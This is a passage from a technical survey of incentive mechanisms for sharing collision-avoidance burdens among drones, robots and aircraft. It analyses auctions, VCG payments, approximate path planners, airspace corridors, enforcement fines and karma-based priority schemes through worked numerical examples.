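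They also state that the bidding converges to a unique equilibrium, but if two robots may offer any price, every split is an equilibrium. Suppose robot 1 asks for 0.9 of the credit and robot 2 for 0.1, both at a price of 1,000. Neither can take more without paying 1,000 per unit, and neither would gain by asking for less. Neither pays anything, because each gets exactly what it asked for and would get no more if the other were absent. The most valuable split is the unique equilibrium only if both bids are honest.

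With three agents, even honest bids do not determine the payments. In the running example, agents 2 and 3 each ask for ½ at 36, and agent 1 wins nothing. If agent 1 honestly bids for ½ at 18, agents 2 and 3 each pay 9, because agent 1 would take any credit either of them gave up. If agent 1 asks for nothing, they pay nothing. Both sets of bids are equilibria with the same split. With complete cost functions, VCG would charge each of agents 2 and 3 15. Agent 2, for example, pays less under PSP because its payment depends only on what agents 1 and 3 currently ask for, and they may have cut their requests in earlier rounds because agent 2 was bidding.

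When only two agents meet and the seller sets no reserve price, neither agent pays anything at an exact honest equilibrium, because if either asked for more than it got, one of the two could gain by changing its bid. All three encounters at the Robotarium involved two robots. At such an equilibrium, robot 1 would have kept 92% of the credit in its last encounter without paying robot 4 or anyone else.

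Zero payments also occur with many bidders. Blazek, Olson and Harris (2025), in *The Effects of Latency on a Progressive Second-Price Auction*, simulated 100 buyers who competed for 1,000 units. The buyers alternated between the usual near-best reply and a "compromise" bid, halfway between what they had asked for and what they had received. The compromise bids gradually removed all unmet requests. Blazek and colleagues then varied the reserve price and averaged the results over 100 random starting points:

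| Reserve price | Total value to buyers | Seller's revenue | Buyers' value minus payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,545 | 0 | 15,545 |
| 6 | 15,545 | 6,000 | 9,545 |
| 12 | 15,537 | 12,000 | 3,537 |
| 14 | 12,623 | 11,021 | 1,602 |
| 16 | 5,785 | 5,344 | 441 |

Without a reserve price, the allocation was as good as any in the table and the revenue was zero. With reserve prices up to 12, the buyers paid exactly the reserve price for all 1,000 units and almost no value was lost. The average bid at these reserve prices was about 13.4. With a reserve price of 14, the seller kept about 210 units, and with 16, about two-thirds of the supply. Blazek and colleagues use the compromise bids to find such equilibria and don't suggest that rational buyers would make them. But the usual bidding procedure can also end at one of these equilibria, since it stops at any equilibrium it reaches.

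### Lying in every round

Payments discourage agents from overstating their costs, so a zero-payment equilibrium balances the budget but removes that deterrent. Suppose agent 1 bids throughout the auction as if its coefficient were 2. The planner sees three identical agents, and each ends up asking for a third of the credit at a price of 48. Everyone gets what they asked for, so nobody pays. The shares are 4, 4 and 4, and agent 1's cost falls from 18 to 8. It would gain the same amount by lying to a planner who used no payments.

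Lazar and Semret's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the other bids stay fixed. Here, agents 2 and 3 reduce their requests in response to agent 1's bids, and by the last round the credit agent 1 wanted is free. Lazar and Semret describe their bidding program as selfish and short-sighted. It takes any immediate gain and never accepts a temporary loss to influence the others.

A reserve price reduces the temptation. If the reserve price is P, with P no more than 36, agent 1's saving from credit c, minus its payment, is

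18(2c − c²) − P·c,

which is at most (36 − P)²/72. With P = 30, the best lie is to act as if the coefficient were 1.4, and it gains only 0.5. Without a reserve price, agent 1 could gain almost 18 by claiming an enormous coefficient, since it would then do almost none of the correction.

However, the planner has to set the reserve price just below a market price it doesn't know. In Blazek and colleagues' simulation, the same buyers competed for the same supply each time, but in a near-collision the market price of credit depends on who is present and on the size of the deficit. For the three agents, the price is 36 when S = 12 and 144 when S = 24, because doubling the correction quadruples its cost.

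The payments also have to go to someone. With a reserve price of 30, agents 2 and 3 each pay 15 on top of a correction cost of 9, so each loses 24. Agent 1 loses 18. Under equal shares without payments, agents 2 and 3 would each lose 16 and agent 1 only 8, so the auction leaves everyone worse off unless the planner returns the money. Returning it without distorting the agents' incentives raises the same difficulties with rebates as before.

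Agent 1 makes half of the correction and receives nothing for it. A two-sided auction would address this by letting agents also offer to take on correction for a price. But *Double-Sided Auction Games for Efficient Resource Allocation* finds that the two-sided version has infinitely many equilibria, which makes it hard for the players to reach the efficient one.

Other iterative methods can also be manipulated. *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws* (Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort, 2013) considers two agents who share one unit of a resource. Each wants the whole unit and bears a cost equal to the square of its shortfall. A leader adjusts the price until the requests add up to one, and both agents pay that price for what they get. If both respond honestly, the price is 1, each gets half, and each has a total cost of ¾, including the payment. If the first agent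 instead asks for a third in every round, the price settles at ⅔ and its total cost falls to ⅔. This agent gains by asking for too little, while agent 1 in the PSP auction gains by asking for too much, but both gain because their false requests change the later rounds.

Tanaka and colleagues propose calculating Groves payments from the outcome of the iterations. They prove that, when private costs may be any quadratic function, no other payments can make following the algorithm the best choice. They require only that the possible gain from cheating shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows, because the iterations approach the best outcome without reaching it exactly. A payment that stays at zero no matter how much agent 1 exaggerates doesn't have the Groves form.

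Bidders can also use early rounds to send each other messages. Klemperer (2002) describes a German spectrum auction in which Mannesmann opened with a bid of 18.18 million marks per megahertz. A 10% raise would bring that to about 20 million, and its competitor T-Mobil read the bid as an offer to split the blocks equally at that price. The auction closed after two rounds, and each company got its half cheaply. In a PSP auction, two drone operators who met every day could agree to pay even less. If each bids a very high price for half the credit, neither wants to deviate and neither pays, even when one operator's detour costs far more than the other's.

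### What the bids give away

Corbin and colleagues present the auction as a way to keep preferences private, since agents never submit their full valuation functions. But every honest bid reveals one point on the agent's marginal value curve, and a few points may be enough to reconstruct the curve if its general shape is known. Agent 2's bid of ½ at a price of 36 reveals its coefficient, because 36 = 36 · a₂ · ½ gives a₂ = 2. The robots' curves have two unknowns, a scale and the constant k, so two different bids would reveal both.

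When the shape of an agent's curve is unknown, the auction does keep part of the curve private. Nobody learns what the agent would pay to avoid the first unit of correction if the bidding never gets near that point. *Market clearing price and equilibria of the progressive second price mechanism* (Maillé, 2007) shows that equilibrium bid prices approach the market-clearing price as the bid fee tends to zero. So an observer who saw only the final bids of honest winners would learn roughly one common price and how much each winner wanted at that price.

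The earlier bids reveal more, and in Lazar and Semret's procedure the other buyers have to see them to work out their own. With about a dozen bids per agent, a competitor could estimate a good part of the curve. This matters most when the same operators meet repeatedly, because a rival can use what it learned in one encounter in the next. An operator that wants to hide its costs then has a reason to bid dishonestly, even if the payments give it none.

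### Enough time to bid

The bidding also has to finish before the agents collide. In the two-boat example, the deficit vanishes after about 1.35 seconds if each boat makes half of the correction. Lazar and Semret's buyers could bid at most once a second, so an average of 11.9 bids would take more than ten seconds. Robots with a fast radio link could bid much more often. At 20 bids per second, 12 bids take 0.6 seconds, and the boats come about 1.2 metres closer in that time. The boats still have to make the correction while they bid, perhaps in equal shares. Corbin and colleagues don't report how many bids their robots needed or how long the bidding took.

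The bidding may never end. Lazar and Semret rely on a convergence proof in Semret's doctoral thesis, and Corbin and colleagues cite a later textbook chapter. But according to Blazek and colleagues, the procedure can fail to converge if the bid fee is too small. A larger fee weakens the efficiency guarantee and gives agents with small stakes less reason to correct their bids. Shi, Zou and Ma (2014), in *A novel algorithm for divisible resource allocations under PSP auction mechanism*, also warn that successive best replies may not converge, and propose a different rule for updating bids. Jia and Caines (2009), in *Equilibria and convergence of auctions on networks*, restrict bids to a grid of values and prove that their version converges to a unique equilibrium on the grid.

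In Blazek and colleagues' simulations with a reserve price of 12, the bidding converged no matter how much they increased the message delays. Some buyers' payments varied considerably from run to run, but the value they received rose and fell with their payments, so their net benefit hardly changed.

In another simulation, 50 buyers each had a twin with the same valuation that checked the market 17 times less often and whose messages took 17 times longer. Both twins ended equally well off, but the faster twin held a useful allocation for more of the time before that. The early rounds hardly matter for a network contract that lasts months, but for two boats they may last as long as the conflict, and the operator with the faster connection would then have an advantage.

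### Sending several bids at once

Most of these difficulties come from the repeated rounds, which agents can avoid by sending more information at the start. Maillé and Tuffin (2004), in *Multibid auctions for bandwidth allocation in communication networks*, let each user submit several bids once. *Pricing the Internet with Multi-Bid Auctions* describes each bid as, again, a quantity with a price per unit. The bids give the auctioneer a rough demand curve for each user, which it can use to compute the market-clearing price, the allocation and the charges. Users don't need to see each other's bids. Tuffin and Maillé, in *Auctioning for Bandwidth in Communication Networks*, explain that the number of bids allowed controls the trade-off between complexity and efficiency.

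Suppose the three agents state how much avoidance credit they want at prices of 54, 36 and 18:

| Price per unit of credit | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| 36 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 18 | ½ | ¾ | ¾ | 2 |

Demand equals supply at a price of 36, so the credits are 0, ½ and ½, as before. To find agent 2's charge, the auctioneer works out who would take its ½ unit if it were absent. Agents 1 and 3 both said they would want more at a price of 18, so agent 2 pays ½ · 18 = 9. If the agents also state their demand at prices of 45 and 27, the charge rises to 12.38. As the number of bids grows, the charge approaches the VCG payment of 15. It can't drift down to zero as in the PSP auction, because the auctioneer keeps unmet requests.

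With the same data, agent 1's lie is unprofitable. If it copies agent 2's three bids, demand at 36 exceeds supply, and dividing the last quarter unit equally gives each agent a third of the credit. Agent 1 saves 10 in correction costs. Without agent 1, agents 2 and 3 would each have had ½, so they lose a third of a unit between them, and agent 1 pays ⅓ · 36 = 12. The lie leaves it 2 worse off, compared with 4 under VCG payments with complete cost functions.

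*Multi-bid versus progressive second price auctions in a stochastic environment* compares the two auctions when users come and go, and reports that the multi-bid auction does better on complexity, revenue and total welfare. Traffic is closer to this setting than to one with a fixed group of buyers, and every arrival in a PSP auction can trigger another round of bidding.

A bid can also contain less information than in the PSP auction. In Yang and Hajek (2007), *VCG-Kelly Mechanisms for Allocation of Divisible Goods*, each buyer sends a single number, w. The network treats w · f(x) as the buyer's valuation of a quantity x, where f is a function fixed in advance, and applies the VCG rule to these valuations. Every equilibrium is efficient if there is enough competition, but otherwise there can be many inefficient ones. Honesty is no longer a dominant strategy, and the buyers still have to find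 the equilibrium. Depending on which f the network chooses, the average price can be anywhere between almost zero and the market-clearing price, so here too the efficient allocation doesn't determine how much each buyer pays.

Submitting several bids at once seems more practical for safety corrections, because an operator could do it before take-off. The operator would state its marginal cost at a few sizes of correction, since nobody knows in advance how large a deficit will be or how many agents will be involved. The planner could then settle each conflict without waiting for bids. But the bids would become outdated as the battery drained or a deadline approached, and the operator would have to send new ones. The planner would also hold several points on every operator's cost curve, even for operators whose aircraft never came near another.

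## Whole trajectories: approximate plans and agents that keep control

Bidding for avoidance credit settles only the deficit at a given moment. A traffic authority may prefer to settle entire flights before take-off, including who waits and who goes around. Many of these choices are either-or, so the planner can't find the best plan by moving small amounts of correction between agents until their marginal costs are equal. *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that finding the best set of collision-free paths is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. Planners for many vehicles therefore accept a good plan that may not be the best. This creates a problem for VCG payments, because the proof that they make honesty optimal requires the planner to find the true minimum.

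### When a lie improves the plan

A survey drone is about to cross the paths of two parcel drones, which do not conflict with each other. A detour would cost the survey drone €5 and each parcel drone €4. As a shortcut, the planner takes the drones in order of reported cost, highest first, and lets each keep its course unless it conflicts with a drone already keeping its own. If all three report honestly, the survey drone flies straight and both parcel drones detour, for a total of €8. The best plan would send only the survey drone around, for €5.

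If one parcel drone reports €6, it goes to the front of the queue. The survey drone then makes the detour and both parcel drones fly straight. Under VCG payments, an agent loses its own true cost plus the others' reported costs, minus an amount it can't influence. The lie reduces that sum from €8 to €5, so the parcel drone gains €3.

This lie is good for the group, but the operator has to guess when to tell it. When the other parcel drone isn't flying, honesty leads to a €4 detour by the remaining parcel drone, whereas the lie leads to a €5 detour by the survey drone and leaves the liar €1 worse off. The best report therefore depends on who else is flying and what they report. Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, give the example of a faulty auction that sells to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. The bidder who values the item most wants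 to bid less than the runner-up, who then wants to bid even lower, and the item may end up with the person who values it least.

An agent's gain from lying can't exceed the planner's error. If the planner's total is never more than €3 above the minimum, an agent can gain at most €3 by lying. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses similar reasoning for a planner that learns the agents' costs from their feedback. If the planner's estimate of an honest agent's cost is within €1 of the true cost for every plan, that agent could have gained at most €2 by giving false feedback, because the error can make the chosen plan look €1 too cheap and a better plan €1 too expensive.

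### Searching a fixed set of plans

A planner can make honesty optimal again without finding the best plan overall. It fixes a set of plans without using the reports, then picks the plan in this set with the lowest reported total and calculates VCG payments within the set. This is an ordinary VCG mechanism with fewer plans to choose from, so the usual proof applies. Such a planner is called maximal-in-range because it maximises welfare over the range of plans it can produce.

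Priority orders are a convenient way to build the set. The planner takes the drones in a given order, and each keeps its course unless it conflicts with a drone before it. Of the six possible orders for the three drones, the two that start with the survey drone cost €8 and the other four cost €5. A random order costs €6 on average, and the cheaper of two different random orders costs €5.20 on average. The draw does not depend on the reports, so no operator can gain by lying.

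But the set may leave out every good plan. If both orders happen to start with the survey drone, the parcel drones must make detours even if these cost them €1,000 each. Nisan and Ronen prove that, for a broad class of problems in which costs have no upper limit, any truthful mechanism with VCG payments either always finds the lowest total cost or sometimes misses it by an arbitrarily large amount. *Amplified Hardness of Approximation for VCG-Based Mechanisms* (2009) notes that most approximation algorithms are not maximal-in-range, so existing software rarely helps.

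Nisan and Ronen also propose a way for agents to improve the plan without lying. Each agent reports its cost and may also submit an appeal, a small program that suggests other inputs for the planner to try. The planner runs its usual method on the reports and on each suggestion, then picks the plan with the lowest total cost according to the reports. The parcel drone could report its true €4 and suggest that the planner also try €6. When both parcel drones are flying, the planner then finds the €5 plan. When only one is flying, the suggestion produces a €5 plan, so the planner keeps the €4 plan it found from the reports.

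An agent may still gain by lying, because a false report might happen to improve the result of someone else's appeal. Nisan and Ronen argue that an agent is unlikely to know of such a case, and that it can submit any other lie it thinks useful as an appeal instead. Appeals add computing time, since each requires at least one more run of the planner.

### Paths for thousands of agents

Friedrich and colleagues apply these ideas to agents on a grid. At each time step, an agent moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Its private information is the value it places on arriving and its cost per step. They propose three truthful mechanisms:

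- An exact search finds the best plan, then runs again without each agent in turn to calculate the VCG payments.
- An exhaustive priority search branches whenever two paths collide, with one branch for each agent that could give way. It follows all branches to the end and picks the best result. The usual version of this search tries the most promising branch first and stops at the first solution, which would let the reports influence which plans it considers.
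- A random search draws, for example, 100 complete priority orders, plans all the paths for each order and keeps the best plan.

The exhaustive and random searches need no further planning to calculate payments. Each agent pays the difference between the others' total cost under the chosen plan and their lowest total cost under any plan already in the set. In the drone example, suppose the set contains both the €5 plan and the €8 plan. Each parcel drone pays €1, because the others lose €5 under the chosen plan and would lose only €4 under the €8 plan. The survey drone pays nothing, but it gets no compensation for its €5 detour because these payments are never negative.

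Friedrich and colleagues tested the mechanisms on standard maps, with 100 random instances per setting and time limits of 60 or 90 minutes. The exact and exhaustive searches ran out of time on larger instances. The random search handled thousands of agents on some three-dimensional maps and achieved higher welfare than a single random order, which stands in for the first-come, first-served rule in EU drone traffic regulations.

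The size of the improvement depends on the assumed costs and values, and Friedrich and colleagues note that they could make it as large as they liked by spreading these more widely. On a three-dimensional map of Paris, even the exact search was barely better than a random order, because the drones had so much room. In a test with 1,810 agents on a grid of 32 by 32 cells, most payments were zero or tiny. The agents can outnumber the cells because they wait off the map until their turn and vanish when they arrive. This is a reasonable model of drones on the ground, but drones already in the air cannot wait off the map.

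*Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* builds on this work. Its planner keeps only the plans that pass fairness tests, then picks the one with the highest total welfare. One test limits the difference in welfare between any two agents. The planner calculates welfare from reported costs, so the set of plans it chooses from is no longer fixed, and a false report can change it.

The paper states without proof that its payments make honesty optimal, but the payment formula can reward lying even without the fairness tests. An agent pays a threshold, the lowest report at which its path changes, multiplied by the number of steps in its path. Suppose an agent gets a four-step path if it reports a cost below €1 per step, and a three-step path otherwise. If its true cost is €0.50 per step, honesty loses it 4 · (0.50 + 1) = €6 in costs and payment, while reporting €1 loses it only 3 · (0.50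 + 1) = €4.50. Charging €1 for the shorter path, which saves one step, and nothing for the longer path would remove the incentive to lie.

Other proposals make less use of reported costs. *Where Paths Collide* (2025), a survey, describes a method that picks the priority order at random and charges agents for the harm they cause others. If the reports can't change the paths, honesty is optimal even without these charges, but the planner also can't use the reports to find a better plan. *Privacy Preserving Mechanisms for Coordinating Airspace Usage in Advanced Air Mobility* (2024) sets prices for regions of airspace in an artificial currency. Ideally, each vehicle gets the route it likes best at those prices and within its budget. The planner needs to know each vehicle's feasible routes and which one it wants most, but not how much it values them.

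### Corridors with movable boundaries

Aircraft move continuously rather than from cell to cell, and the planner may not want to dictate their exact paths. Chakrabarti and Dixit (September 2026) give each aircraft a region of airspace that moves with time. At every time step, each pair of aircraft has a boundary between them, perpendicular to the line that joins them. A number μ between 0 and 1 sets the boundary's position, giving aircraft i a fraction μ of the space between them and aircraft j the remaining 1 − μ.

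The planner sets the boundaries in three stages:

1. It looks for collision-free paths for all aircraft with the lowest total reported cost. These paths determine the directions of the boundaries.
2. For each aircraft separately, it works out where that aircraft would like the boundaries to be, then averages the conflicting wishes. If one aircraft would like 80% of the space and the other 60%, the first gets (0.8 + 1 − 0.6)/2 = 60% and the other gets 40%.
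3. It fixes the regions and checks that every aircraft can still fly a path inside its own. It then removes each aircraft in turn and repeats the whole calculation to find the payments.

The aircraft receive their regions and payments and plan their own flights. The regions don't overlap and include a safety margin, so aircraft that stay inside them cannot collide. Averaging doesn't account for how much a boundary matters to each aircraft, so the result may not have the lowest total cost. Chakrabarti and Dixit therefore call their mechanism "incentive-aware" rather than truthful, and they give no limit on how much an aircraft could gain by lying.

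In Chakrabarti and Dixit's 70 simulated landings, one of three aircraft overstated its costs 100-fold, which raised the total cost to all three by about 3.1 million on average. Without payments, the liar gained 0.24 million while the other two together lost about 3.3 million. With payments, the liar lost 2.74 million, so it bore most of the harm. They do not report in how many runs the liar still gained.

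The simulation tested only one kind of lie, in which an aircraft multiplied all its reported costs by 100. This doesn't change which path the aircraft would choose for itself, so it mainly affects the first stage. An aircraft that exaggerated the importance of speed relative to control effort could also shift the boundaries it appears to want in the second stage.

The movable boundaries themselves made little difference. With honest reports, the total cost was only 0.04% lower than with boundaries fixed halfway between the aircraft. The fixed boundaries would also save computing time, which is the method's main weakness:

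| Aircraft | Central optimisations | Central computing time | Computing time per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 147 s | 2.26 s |
| 4 | 26 | 347 s | 2.30 s |
| 5 | 37 | 924 s | 2.34 s |

For N aircraft, the planner must solve N² + 2N + 2 optimisation problems, and each takes longer as N grows. In the basic example, the three aircraft land within 22 seconds, and planning takes almost seven times as long as that. Several computers could share the work, because the payment calculations are independent. The method is currently suitable for scheduled landings but not for sudden conflicts, where a PSP auction could be faster because it divides only one number.

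### Agents that choose their own trajectory

The corridor payments depend on what the aircraft report, not on how they fly. Without separate regions, an agent could accept its plan and then depart from it in a way that harms the others. Chen and colleagues let agents choose their own trajectories but make them pay for the consequences.

In the first stage of their mechanism, agents report their costs and their constraints, such as the distance they need from other vehicles. The planner then recommends the trajectories with the lowest total reported cost. In the second stage, each agent chooses its own trajectory and pays

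p_i = (the others' reported costs, given the trajectory that agent i actually takes) − h_i.

If this trajectory breaks a constraint that another agent reported, the charge is infinite. As before, h_i may not depend on agent i's report.

Agent i can now influence the outcome through both its report and its trajectory. It chooses both to minimise its own true cost plus the others' reported costs. This sum can't be lower than its minimum over all joint trajectories, and the agent achieves that minimum by reporting honestly and following the recommendation, as long as the others follow theirs. If a headwind makes the recommended trajectory costlier than expected, the agent can still change course, but it gains only if it saves more than the change adds to the others' costs.

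Agents can't disobey if the planner controls everything itself. Hespanhol and Aswani (2019), in *Surrogate Optimal Control for Strategic Multi-Agent Systems*, consider a building manager who sets the heating and cooling in every apartment. Tenants can misreport their preferences but can't override the controls. They send a limited list of numbers instead of a full cost function. The honesty guarantee is weaker because it holds only at a Nash equilibrium. A warehouse operator could run its visitors' robots this way, but competing airlines are unlikely to hand over their controls.

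### Priorities that depend on reports

When the planner gives some agents more weight than others, Chen and colleagues make agent i pay for agent j's cost multiplied by w_j/w_i. An agent can exploit this if the weights depend on the reports, as they do in their simulation with six vehicles. That simulation uses weights of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and gives larger weights to vehicles that have farther to go or need less distance from others.

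If vehicle 6 is honest, it has a weight of 1 and pays 32 times the cost it causes the vehicle with the highest weight. By claiming to need less distance than it does, it gets the weight of 32 and pays only half the cost it causes the vehicle with a weight of 16. With VCG payments alone, this lie reduces its total cost from 62.9 to 1.7, an even larger gain than it could get by reporting a false destination.

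Chen and colleagues therefore add a charge for any vehicle that departs from its recommended trajectory. The charge equals the others' total reported cost multiplied by the largest possible ratio between two weights. They assume that the planner will recommend a trajectory that suits the false report, so the liar will want to fly a different one. In the simulation, the charge raises the liar's total cost to 162.3.

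The charge does nothing against a liar that is happy to follow its recommendation, which is a serious gap when agents divide a safety correction. Suppose that only agents 1 and 2 from the running example share the 12 units, and that the planner counts the cost of the agent with the higher reported coefficient twice. With honest reports, agent 1 makes 9.6 units and agent 2 makes 2.4. Leaving out h₁, agent 1's cost plus payment is

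46.08 + 2 · 5.76 = 57.6.

If agent 1 reports a coefficient just above 2, its cost gets the double weight and its share falls to about 4 units. Its cost plus payment is then about

8 + ½ · 64 = 40.

Agent 1 has no reason to depart from this share, because contributing less would break the safety constraint and contributing more would raise its cost. The extra charge therefore never applies, and the lie saves agent 1 about 17.6.

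Honest agents can also incur the charge, because it applies to every departure from the recommendation. A vehicle that swerves to avoid a bird would owe as much as one that lied and took the same path. This partly defeats the purpose of letting agents adapt to local conditions.

### What an authority can verify

An authority can charge for a broken promise only if it can detect one. A missing share of a correction is fairly easy to detect, at least in principle. In the two-boat example, each boat has a control authority of 12 and must turn at 0.5 radians per second to contribute 6 units. If a boat's track shows that it turned at only 0.4 radians per second, it contributed 4.8 units, and the authority can charge it for the missing 1.2.

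A finite charge is enough to deter shortfalls. Suppose agent 1 in the three-agent example contributes 5 units instead of 6, which saves it 5.5. If agents 2 and 3 notice in time, they can make up half a unit each, at a total extra cost of 6.5. Charging agent 1 that 6.5 makes the shortfall unprofitable. If the authority detects only half of such shortfalls, the charge must be more than 11. Because a charge cannot undo a collision, the other agents must also be able to compensate in time to prevent one.

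Small shortfalls may be impossible to prove. If the authority can measure a boat's rate of turn only to within 0.05 radians per second, a boat could contribute 5.4 units instead of 6 and attribute the shortfall to measurement error. The planner could assign 6.6 units to each boat, so that the two would still contribute a total of 12 if each fell short by 0.6. With quadratic costs, this would raise the cost by 21% for boats that deliver their full share.

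Corridors are easier to monitor because the authority only has to check whether an aircraft crossed a boundary, without reconstructing its controls or its share. It can also leave a gap between regions to allow for errors in the position data.

A vehicle's nominal plan is much harder to verify. The authority can measure how much a boat turned, but not how much it would have turned if the other boat hadn't been there. It can therefore enforce the declared course plus the assigned share, which is enough for safety, but it can't tell from a single encounter whether the declared course was genuine.

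Costs are harder still. Shao, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement*, study fines for false bids in local electricity trading, where the planner always achieves at least a fraction α of the best possible welfare. They propose a fine of more than

(1 − α) · C/ρ,

where C is the most that any one agent can add to welfare and ρ is the probability of detecting a false bid. They tested fines in a simulation with agents that learned how to bid. When α was at least 0.8, more than 90% of bids were honest to within the tolerance. When α was 0.6 or less, the agents consistently learned to misreport.

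The formula sets the fine too low for some planners. In the example of the survey drone and the two parcel drones, let each flight be worth €10, with a detour costing the survey drone €10 and each parcel drone €9.99. The planner that favours the highest reported cost sends both parcel drones around, so welfare is about 10 instead of 20, and α is about ½. With C = 10 and perfect detection, the formula gives a fine of just over €5, but a parcel drone gains almost €10 by reporting a cost slightly above €10. The simulation was unlikely to reveal this problem, because Shao and colleagues created each approximate allocation by finding the best one and scaling it down.

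Their fine also requires the authority to compare a bid with the agent's true valuation. An electricity network might be able to estimate this from meter readings, but a drone authority asks for reports because it cannot observe what a missed wedding photograph is worth. It could learn something from an operator's past flights, for example by checking whether drones that declared a straight course flew straight when nothing was in the way.

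## Repeated encounters: credits, quotas and learning bidders

Past flights can expose false declarations, and they can also help decide who gets priority later. If operators meet others every day, one that gives way today can receive priority tomorrow, and this promise can replace money. Frequent meetings also make it possible to even out burdens over weeks instead of within each encounter.

### Why a single encounter reveals so little without payments

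Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that dictatorship is the only truthful rule if agents may have any preferences over three or more options. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) cites a later theorem by Aanund Hylland that also covers lotteries and how strongly agents prefer one outcome to another. Hylland's theorem shows that a truthful rule that never misses a chance to help one agent without hurting another must be a random dictatorship. Such a rule draws an agent by lot and lets it choose, then draws another to choose among any outcomes that tie as the first agent's favourite.

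In the three-agent example, the first two agents drawn would each choose a share of zero, and the last would have to make all 12 units. This costs 120 on average, three times as much as equal shares. Equal shares are also truthful, and no agent could do less without another doing more. The theorem does not cover them because it allows for any preferences, including preferences about other agents' shares, whereas here everyone knows that each agent only wants a smaller share. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022), in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, mention another exception, in which each agent owns one item to trade.

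The planner needs to know how much each agent minds its share, so knowing only how agents rank the divisions doesn't help much. Without payments, an agent will send whichever report gives it the smallest share, so a truthful rule can't let an agent's share depend on its own report. With two agents, this leaves only fixed splits. Agent 1's share can't depend on its own report, and because the two shares add up to 12, it can't depend on agent 2's report either.

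With three agents, a report may still shift the burden between the other two, but this doesn't lower costs on average. If the coefficients are independent of one another, agent i's share is unrelated to a_i, and its expected cost is

½ · (average of a_i) · (average of Δ_i²).

For a given average share, this is lowest when the share is constant. So no truthful rule without payments can beat the best fixed split on average.

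### Rationing high claims

When agents meet often, the planner can limit how many times each may claim a high cost. Elokda and colleagues illustrate this in a 2025 paper with a highway whose priority lanes have room for half the drivers on each of two days. Each driver gets one token and gives it up on the day they use the lanes. Suppose using the lanes is worth €10 to a driver in a hurry and €1 to one who isn't, and each driver is equally likely to be either on each day. A driver who isn't in a hurry on the first day and keeps the token has at least a 50% chance of using it on the second, when it will be worth €5.50 on average. Keeping the token is therefore worth at least €2.75, more than the €1 gained by spending it on the first day.

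Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein extended this idea in 2007 to any number of rounds and cost levels. Each agent must claim each cost level as often as that level's known probability predicts. Suppose two delivery drones, A and B, meet four times, and each time giving way would cost each drone either €1 or €10, with equal probability. Each drone must claim the high cost twice and the low cost twice. The drone with the higher claim passes, and a coin toss settles ties.

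Suppose A's costs in the four meetings are €1, €1, €10 and €10, and B's are €10, €1, €1 and €10. If both are honest, the total loss is €13. Tossing a coin every time or strictly taking turns would cost €22 on average. If A falsely claims a high cost in the first meeting, it gets a coin toss instead of having to yield, which saves it 50 cents on average. But it must then claim a low cost in the third or fourth meeting, which costs it €5 on average.

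In this case the true costs fit the quota exactly. With four meetings, a given drone has only a 3 in 8 chance of having exactly two high costs, and otherwise it must make at least one false claim to meet the quota. With 100 meetings, it must make about four false claims on average. Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem, as Elokda and colleagues present it, states that the most an agent can gain by lying approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, provided the others are as honest as their quotas allow.

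The planner must know how often each operator's costs are high, and an operator would gain by exaggerating this when the planner sets the quotas. Elokda and colleagues also object that the scheme must end at a set time, since an endless series of encounters would require an unlimited supply of tokens.

### Four meetings with karma

Karma economies, which build on earlier work by Andrea Censi and others, avoid both problems by letting agents earn back what they spend. In the 2022 version, each encounter has four steps:

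1. Each of the two agents has a private balance of karma, which it can't buy with money.
2. Each submits a sealed bid no higher than its balance.
3. The higher bidder passes and the other yields, with a coin toss for ties.
4. The winner pays its bid, either to the agent that yielded or into a pool that the system divides among all agents.

Suppose drones A and B have the same costs as before, start with 10 karma each and pay each other directly. The bids are made up.

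| Meeting | Cost of yielding, A and B | Bids, A and B | Passes | Karma afterwards, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1, €10 | 2, 6 | B | 16, 4 |
| 2 | €1, €1 | 2, 1 | A | 14, 6 |
| 3 | €10, €1 | 7, 1 | A | 7, 13 |
| 4 | €10, €10 | 6, 8 | B | 15, 5 |

The total loss is again €13, although nobody told the planner how often costs are high. Each drone passes twice. A loses €11 and B only €2, but A enters the fifth meeting with three times B's karma.

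Now suppose A bids 8 in the first meeting to save €1. A passes but has only 2 karma left, while B has 18. In the second meeting A bids nothing, B passes for 1, and A's balance rises to 3. When A's cost is €10 in the third meeting, it can bid only 3, and B can easily bid 4 to save €1. A loses €21 over the four meetings instead of €11.

This kind of karma scheme gives one agent the entire right of way, so when costs are quadratic, it costs as much as other all-or-nothing splits.

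### How patient agents bid

Karma has value only in later encounters, which makes it hard to predict how agents will bid. Elokda and colleagues therefore modelled a large population in which agents are repeatedly paired at random. They proved that for every average amount of karma there is at least one stationary Nash equilibrium, in which the distribution of karma stays the same over time. They left open whether there is only one, and whether agents that learn by experience will reach it.

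In one model, agents usually lose 1 by yielding but occasionally have an urgent trip and lose 10, and they often know about the urgent trip one encounter in advance. In the computed equilibrium, agents bid more when their trip is urgent and rarely spend all their karma. Those with little karma bid zero when they expect an urgent trip next, to save up for it.

Elokda and colleagues then simulated 200 agents with 1,000 encounters each. When the agents cared enough about the future, total losses came close to those under an all-knowing planner that always lets the more urgent agent pass. Karma also spread passages and losses much more evenly than that planner did. These results require only that the more urgent agent usually bids more, even if bids don't equal costs. The proof that VCG payments make honesty optimal assumes that a unit of payment is always worth the same to an agent. It doesn't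 carry over to karma, which is worth more to an agent that is about to run out.

In another test, some vehicles were urgent more often than the rest of the fleet, which was urgent 10% of the time:

| Vehicles with frequent urgency | Chance of passing with karma | Chance with the all-knowing planner |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the fleet, urgent 20% of the time | 47.3% | 54.5% |
| 10% of the fleet, urgent 50% of the time | 43.6% | 68.0% |
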